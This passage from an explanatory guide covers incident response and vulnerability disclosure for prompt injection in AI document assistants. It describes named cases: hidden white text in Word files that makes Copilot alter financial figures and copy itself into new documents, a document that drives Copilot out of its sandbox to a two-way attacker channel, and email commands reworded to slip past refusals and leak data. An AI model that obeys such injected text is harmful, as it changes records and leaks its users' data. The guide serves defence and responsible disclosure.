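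4. **List every session that read the file.** The search should start from the file's arrival, and include sessions that received only an extract from a search index.
5. **Trace what came from it.** For each of those sessions, staff list the documents, emails, record changes and memory entries it produced. They then list the sessions that read any of these, and repeat until the search finds nothing new.

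Step 5 can produce a long list. If a weekly report used the malicious invoice and a month-end summary used that report, the list includes every session that used the summary. Many of these sessions will be harmless, so staff should first check the ones that sent something out or changed a record.

The Coalition for Secure AI provides a sample playbook for prompt injection. When the injection is in retrieved material, the steps are to filter the document more strictly, alert the security team and log the event. The playbook has no separate step for finding earlier sessions in which the assistant read the document, so an operator that adopts it should add one.

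### Why deleting the file isn't enough

By the time anyone deletes the PDF, its text may be in several other places. A search index holds a copy of each passage, along with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning). The assistant's memory may contain an instruction from the file, and new sessions will read that instruction. Generated documents can contain it too, as when Copilot copied hidden text into new Word files.

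| Where the text survives | How to remove it |
| --- | --- |
| Search index | Delete every passage with the file's label, then rebuild the affected part of the index |
| Generated documents | Withdraw them and write them again from clean sources |
| Memory | Restore a copy from before the file arrived, or delete everything the affected sessions wrote |
| Open conversations | End them, because the file's text is still in the prompt |
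| Backups | Check restored files against the list of blocked hashes |

Searching for the attacker's exact words will miss some copies, because a model may have paraphrased them. The list of sessions is a better guide to what needs cleaning. For the same reason, writing a report again is safer than deleting a suspicious sentence from it.

Staff should then repeat the original request several times in a test account with every tool disabled, and check what the assistant retrieves. The company can turn the assistant's tools back on one at a time, starting with those that can do the least damage, and watch the logs more closely for a few weeks.

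### Altered figures

In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's hypothetical cases, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ, and its customer-service assistant starts telling people that all returns are free. Returns overwhelm the warehouse, but the firm that supplied the model and the firm that adapted it both report that it is working normally. In another case, an injected report makes an agent ship unordered goods at night.

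To find altered figures, staff should compare the results of each session on the list with the source documents, using page images or ordinary software. They shouldn't ask the assistant to check its own work. They also need to find out who relied on each wrong figure, because correcting a spreadsheet doesn't recover an overpayment or inform a lender who received the old version.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends restoring from a known good state when an incident has altered data. Restoring a whole supplier database to last month's copy would also erase a month of legitimate changes, so it is usually better to reverse only the affected entries, using the old values in the log. Before restoring an old account number, someone should confirm it with the supplier by phone.

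### When to notify a data-protection authority

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal-data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Altering figures can therefore count as a breach if they are about identifiable people. For example, a hidden instruction that changes a self-employed supplier's bank details probably causes a breach. A blocked attempt doesn't count if it exposed and changed nothing.

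The organisation responsible for the data must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If the company establishes at 4 p.m. on Friday that its assistant emailed applicants' CVs to a stranger, it has until 4 p.m. on Monday. It can send what it knows by then and add details later. A vendor that processes the data on the company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

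These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU backed a 96-hour deadline and a requirement to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). This is a negotiating position, and talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have agreed their own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Companies should keep working to 72 hours until a new law takes effect. Other countries and industries have their own deadlines, so before any incident, an operator should ask a lawyer which ones apply.

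Good logs make the decision easier because they show whose data the session read and whether any of it left the company. An operator that kept only hashes may have to assume that the attacker received everything the assistant could open.

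## How should a vulnerability in a document assistant be reported?

A company that has cleaned up after a malicious file may have found a flaw that affects every other customer of the same assistant. The usual way to report such a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix it and agrees with them on when to make it public. The finder can be a member of an operator's staff, a customer or an independent researcher.

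### From private report to publication

1. **Private report.** The finder sends the details to the vendor's security contact. If someone is already using the flaw in real attacks, the first line should mention it, because the vendor may then have legal deadlines to meet.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that a person has read the report and opens a case.
3. **Reproduction.** The vendor repeats the attack on its own systems. With a language model this can easily stall, since the same file may work on one attempt and fail on the next.
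4. **Fix.** The vendor changes something, and the finder tries the attack again, including versions the vendor hasn't seen.
5. **Agreed date.** Many finders allow 90 days from the first report, and the two sides can extend this if a fix is close.
6. **Publication.** The finder and the vendor explain what the flaw was, who was affected and what customers still have to do.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder should try a second contact, such as the operator's account manager, and then a national coordinator. Each EU country has named a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as its coordinator. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does similar work. Its policy is normally to publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, so a finder who involves a coordinator gives up some control over the publication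 date.

An operator shouldn't wait for any of this before protecting itself. It can switch off the affected tool on the day it finds the flaw.

### Finding the part at fault

A document assistant usually combines software from several companies, and a report sent to the wrong one can go unread for weeks. The finder can narrow down which company's software is at fault by changing one part at a time.

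| Part | Test | Sign that the fault is here | Who can fix it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's settings | Repeat the attack in a new account with default settings | The attack stops working | The operator |
| Text extractor | Run the file through the extractor alone | The text differs from the page | The extractor's maker, or the application vendor that chose it |
| Connector (software that links the assistant to another system) | Send the same tool call from an ordinary script | The connector accepts a call it should refuse | The connector's maker |
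| Application | Check what happened between the proposed call and its effect | The call skipped a required approval, or data left through a link or image | The application vendor |
| Model | Give the model the same text and tool descriptions through its API | The model proposes the same action | The model's vendor |

The last test will often come out positive because current models sometimes follow injected text, but that doesn't necessarily make the model's vendor the best recipient of the report. Two flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2026 show that the fault can be far from where the attack begins.

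The first was in Excel. Microsoft's advisory described a failure to neutralise input properly when generating a web page, an old kind of bug that lets an attacker run their own code in the page. According to TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026), the attack combined that bug with indirect prompt injection, so that Copilot could send out data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed it with an ordinary Excel update.

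In the second, called ChatMate, a victim uploaded a document with hidden instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The instructions made Copilot break out of the sandbox where it runs code and open a two-way channel to the attacker, who could then ask Copilot for documents containing passwords. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the software that runs containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox couldn't reach the internet, but the machine underneath it could. A report saying only that Copilot followed hidden text would have missed this flaw. The security company Rubrik reported it in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April and paid a reward of $48,000.

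If the tests don't settle whom to contact, the application vendor is usually the best first choice. It can see most parts of the system and knows whom to contact about the others. When a finder writes to several companies, they should all work to the same publication date, or the first to publish will expose the rest.

### What the report should contain

For ordinary software, a list of steps is often enough, because the same steps give the same result. A report about a document assistant also needs counts. Here is what one might contain for the invoice assistant:

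| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | The application, model and extractor versions, with the date and time of every run |
| Settings | Default settings, except that the operator had added the supplier database |
| User's request | "Check this invoice", typed in a new session each time |
| Test file | A one-page PDF with a hidden line asking for a test supplier's account number to become 00000000 |
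| Control file | The same PDF without the hidden line |
| Attempts and successes | The model proposed the change in 7 of 20 runs with the test file and none of 20 with the control |
| Resulting action | The database changed the record all seven times, with no approval request |

The last row is the most important and the easiest to leave out. If the model proposes a harmful call and the software refuses it, the attempt reveals a weakness in the model but does the operator no harm. The report should always separate the calls the model proposed from the calls that ran.

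The test file should do something visible and harmless in a test account. Because it still contains an injection, it could steer any AI tool the vendor uses to sort incoming reports. The reporter should therefore send it in a password-protected archive, with a plain warning in the covering message.

Seven successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%. That estimate is precise enough for a report, and the vendor can use it to decide how many times to test a fix. An unfixed attack that works 35% of the time would fail five times in a row about 12% of the time, but it would almost never fail 20 times in a row. If the attack works only 5% of the time, it would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, and the vendor would need 59 clean runs to be reasonably confident that a fix worked.

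### The Copilot for Word case

The report of the attack on Copilot for Word, in which hidden text altered figures and copied itself into new documents, is the best-documented recent example of the whole reporting process. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Måløy (2026) describes sending Microsoft reproduction steps, videos, his assumptions about the environment and the exact prompts he used. He also told the company he planned to publish after 90 days.

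The hidden prompt told the model to copy and conceal it, describing the copying as source tracking and the concealment as formatting for readability. The model received the white text as ordinary text, because Word removes colour and font size before passing on a document's contents. Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads such a file, a market analysis, from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised.

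| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to the Microsoft Security Response Center |
| 9 March | Microsoft acknowledges the report and opens a case |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases its first mitigation, a new version of the feature called Edit with Copilot |
| 9 April | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but that a new prompt, which manipulates financial figures, does |
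| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | Måløy moves publication to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases its second mitigation, an upgrade of the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy makes the attack work again, this time with the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, 144 days after his first report |

After the second mitigation failed, Måløy offered Microsoft about two more weeks, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026). The attack still worked on the day he published, and he withheld his exact wording.

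Microsoft gave a different impression in a statement to The Register, quoted by TechRadar. It said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher", and thanked him for coordinating. It also said it uses several layers of safeguards and keeps strengthening them, and it advised customers to install updates, be careful with content from unknown sources and review AI-generated text before using it. It gave no date for a complete fix.

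Both accounts can be true if "the findings" means only the specific prompts Måløy sent. But Microsoft's sentence could easily lead a customer to think the problem was over, and Måløy's result on 28 July is better evidence of whether it was. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that Måløy praised Microsoft's engagement, so bad faith on either side doesn't explain the disagreement.

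Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a later fix for the whole class of attack. Microsoft may have improved its safeguards since July without saying so. An operator can check its own copy of Copilot with a harmless version of the test, in which the hidden instruction is only to put a nonsense word in the draft. A clean result would be mildly reassuring, for the reason the second mitigation illustrates.

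### A blocked wording and a removed cause

Microsoft's first mitigation stopped one prompt, but less than a day after confirming this, Måløy found another that worked. Its second mitigation took three months and worked for a day. A newer model may well follow hidden instructions less often, but that wouldn't fix the vulnerability, since in this case the attacker only had to change the wording.

Måløy thinks the cause is hard to remove because a model has to read a document before it can judge whether the document is hostile, and by then the text has already influenced it. He also thinks a separate detector would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a good reason not to expect any detector to catch every attack, but ordinary software could still make this one much less dangerous. Word could remove invisible text before the model sees it. It could also disallow white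 text on a white page in documents that Copilot generates, which would leave the copied instructions visible to the next reader. Neither change would stop an instruction printed in black or fully protect the figures, but both would work regardless of the attacker's wording.

Microsoft similarly wrote in a June post about AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News, that prompting alone isn't a reliable security boundary and that deterministic systems should control access to memory.

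A later set of Copilot flaws called ReLeak followed the same pattern. Researchers at Cato AI Labs hid a command in an email. Copilot refused it when it was a direct instruction but obeyed when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Microsoft had restricted which images the browser could load, to stop Copilot from leaking data through image addresses, so the researchers used Teams, where the restriction didn't apply. In a second version, Copilot saved a document containing the address to Microsoft's cloud storage, and a background service that inspects files opened it. A third used Copilot's tool for running code. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

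Those patches are more useful than blocking a phrase, because closing an outbound route stops every attack that relies on it, however the attack is worded. The Word attack has no such route to close, because the damage is a changed document and the feature is meant to change documents.

When a vendor announces a fix, the finder should ask what changed. If the vendor added a filter or switched to a new model, the finder should try the attack again with different words, another language, visible text and a different harmful task. If software now blocks the action, the finder should look for another way to achieve the same effect.

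### Publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed

Måløy's two earlier reports on Copilot in 2026 described flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. This time he had to choose between publishing an attack that still worked and staying silent indefinitely. He argues that organisations can't reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about, and that silence would have given them no extra protection.

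The case against publication is that attackers can learn from it too. Withholding the prompt offers limited protection, because attackers can have a language model rewrite failed injections until one works, as Chen and colleagues did. After Måløy described the mechanism, a competent attacker could probably have built a version within days.

Publication still seems right. Microsoft had had 144 days and two chances, and it had no date for a complete fix, so another month would probably have changed little. The basic trick was also old. Willison notes that people already hide white text in job applications, and he was not surprised that no mitigation covered the full class of attacks. Most importantly, customers could act on the news by keeping outside files away from the folders Copilot searches and checking figures in generated reports against their sources.

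A short delay makes more sense when the vendor expects to fix the flaw next week and customers can't protect themselves, because waiting then has little downside and prevents harm. An immediate warning makes more sense when attackers are already using the flaw, because it would inform their victims without teaching the attackers anything new.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors generally distinguish between a model that says something it shouldn't and an attack that harms another person. A user who talks a model into writing something offensive has found a problem with its training, which most security teams won't treat as a vulnerability. A file that makes the assistant act against its user is much more likely to count as one.

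When Google opened its bug bounty for AI products in October 2025, it accepted reports of unauthorised actions and leaks of private data, and directed reports of jailbreaks and bad content to its ordinary feedback channels. OpenAI's safety bug bounty of March 2026 accepted reports of injected text that hijacks another person's agent, if the attack worked at least half the time. Vendors revise these terms, so anyone who finds a vulnerability should read the current ones before writing a report.

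OpenAI's threshold makes sense for deciding whom to pay, because it excludes one-off flukes, but it is a poor measure of risk. The invoice attack above worked in 35% of runs, which is below the threshold, but a thief who can send three invoices would probably succeed with at least one. An operator that finds such an attack should report it anyway and state what it could cost.

Written terms don't guarantee a consistent decision. Anthropic closed the report of the weakness later used against Claude Cowork, and afterwards accepted that closing it was a mistake. If a report is closed, the finder should reply once, explaining clearly how the weakness harms another user, whether by moving money or leaking data, before going to a coordinator.

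### CVE identifiers

A CVE identifier is a public reference number for a single vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program authorises organisations to assign the numbers, and large vendors usually do so for their own products. The finder can ask a coordinator or the program itself for one if the vendor isn't authorised. If an authorised vendor declines to assign one, the finder can dispute the decision.

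The system for numbering vulnerabilities developed around software that customers install, where they can use the number to find out which version to replace. It suits cloud assistants less well, but Microsoft has assigned numbers to several Copilot flaws that it fixed on its own servers. Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* describes one of these, SearchLeak, in which a crafted link put instructions into Copilot's enterprise search. Another was CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws that Microsoft learned of in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

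| Flaw | Identifier | What customers had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excel and Copilot | CVE-2026-26144 | Install the March update |
| ChatMate | CVE-2026-32193 | Nothing |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Nothing |
| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | Nothing, since the patch was on Microsoft's servers |
| Måløy's Outlook attacks | CVE-2026-55145 | Make sure the external sender flag is on in Exchange Online |
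| Måløy's Word attack | None found by The Hacker News | Reduce exposure, since no complete fix existed |

The Outlook entry suggests that Microsoft sometimes gives numbers to cases where a model simply follows hidden text, as well as to software bugs. As iTnews describes it, hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot shift the times in a calendar summary, put internal material into replies to an attacker, or report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. Shifting the times is very close to halving the figures in a report. The likely difference is that Microsoft had a fix to announce only for the Outlook case, though it hasn't explained its reasoning.

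An operator that watches only CVE lists would have missed the Word attack, so it should also follow its vendors' notices and at least one news source on AI security. When a CVE is published, someone should read the entry even if the flaw is in a cloud service, because some fixes, like the one for Outlook, depend on a setting that the operator controls.

### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

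Testing someone else's system without permission can be a crime, even if the tester means well and damages nothing. A safe harbour is a promise by the system's owner not to take legal action against people who test it within stated rules. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and other countries have their own rules.

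The promise covers only systems owned by the company that made it. If a researcher sends a test invoice to the company's assistant, the file may pass through a mail provider, a cloud host and a model vendor, and the company can't give permission on their behalf. The vendor's terms of use may also forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. A careful researcher therefore avoids most of these problems by testing in their own account with their own files. An operator that wants to test a vendor's product should read the vendor's policy first, since paying for the product doesn't in itself give permission to test it.

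### When the operator receives the report

Operators receive reports as well as send them. A supplier might notice that an invoice assistant's emails contain another company's order numbers, or a job applicant might discover that hidden text in an application raises its score. If they can't find anyone to tell, they may give up or post the problem online.

**Contact address.** A small company needs only an address such as "security@" that at least two people read. The address should appear on the website and in security.txt, a file with a standard location where researchers know to look. The invoice assistant must not have access to this mailbox, because the reports in it will contain working attacks.

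The policy should name the assistants and channels that people may test, and the results the company wants reported, such as a file that triggers a tool call or exposes someone else's data. It should forbid sending test files to the live invoice mailbox, because a clerk might pay a fake invoice. Researchers will need a test account with invented suppliers instead.

**Response times.** Most companies could reasonably reply within two working days, give a first assessment within ten and send an update every two weeks. It is better to promise a slower reply than to miss a deadline. If the flaw is in a vendor's product, the company should, with the finder's consent, pass the report to the vendor within a day or two and tell the finder whom it has contacted.

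**Safe harbour.** A lawyer should check the wording, but it can be short:

> If you follow this policy in good faith, we will treat your testing as authorised and will not take legal action against you or ask the authorities to. Use only test accounts and files you made yourself. If you come across anyone else's data, stop, tell us, and don't keep or share it. We cannot give permission on behalf of the companies that supply our software.

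The company can ask finders to wait 90 days and to talk with it before they publish, but it shouldn't ask them to promise permanent silence. Staff should also check whether the flaw has already leaked data. If it has, the report is the start of an incident, and the deadlines for notifying a data-protection authority apply.

### Who must report under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has made some reporting compulsory since 11 September 2026. The duty applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold or given away commercially in the EU. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out that it covers products on the market before that date. On 11 December 2027 it extends to "stewards", the Act's term for organisations that look after open-source software.

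An operator that only uses a document assistant isn't its manufacturer and has no duty to report under these rules. Whether the vendor has a duty depends largely on where the software runs. According to European Commission guidance summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the rules cover software that users download or install but regularly exclude software that runs remotely. A browser extension or phone app counts as a product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026).

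Many assistants fall partly on each side of this line. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) explains that remote processing is covered when it is essential to a product's core functions. An installed desktop agent that can't work without its vendor's servers is therefore probably covered, along with those servers. An invoice assistant that clerks open on a web page probably isn't, though other EU laws on network security and financial services may apply. An operator that publishes its own assistant as a phone app could become a manufacturer itself and should take legal advice before releasing it.

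The duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. An attacker taking over the channel that delivers the product's updates would be a severe incident. A flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has abused doesn't have to be reported. The Word attack wouldn't have qualified on the evidence Måløy published, even if the rules had been in force in July.

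The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

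A manufacturer counts as aware of an event once it is reasonably certain, after a prompt first assessment, that the event has happened. A convincing message from an operator can therefore start the manufacturer's deadline, which is another reason to put any evidence of real attacks at the top of a report.

Under the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, either a corrective or a mitigating measure starts the 14-day deadline for the final report. A vendor that blocks one wording of a prompt injection may therefore have to file that report within two weeks, even though other wordings still work.

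Manufacturers file reports through a single website that ENISA runs and address them to the CSIRT of the country where they have their main EU establishment. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a notification sent to the wrong country's team may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to send it again. It also reports that the platform has no automated interface yet, so a person has to fill in the form before the reporting deadline.

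The platform's countdown can mislead that person because, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, it shows the second report as due 48 hours after the manufacturer submits the first. If a manufacturer becomes aware at 9 a.m. on Monday and sends its early warning at 11 a.m., the countdown will show 11 a.m. on Wednesday, although the legal deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday. ComplexDiscovery says that the Act's fines appear to apply only from 11 December 2027 and that it found no official guidance on enforcement before then.

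Researchers and operators can't use the platform at present because it doesn't accept voluntary reports, and ENISA hasn't said when it will. Those who need a coordinator should write to their national CSIRT directly.

The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and all users where appropriate, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. An operator whose assistant falls outside the Act can ask for the same notice in its contract. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations is your organisation ready for 11 September* advises manufacturers to require early notice of vulnerabilities from their own suppliers and to expect business customers to ask them for the same. For a document assistant, the contract should cover hidden instructions that make the assistant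 act or leak data, because a vendor might otherwise argue that a model following text in a file isn't a vulnerability.
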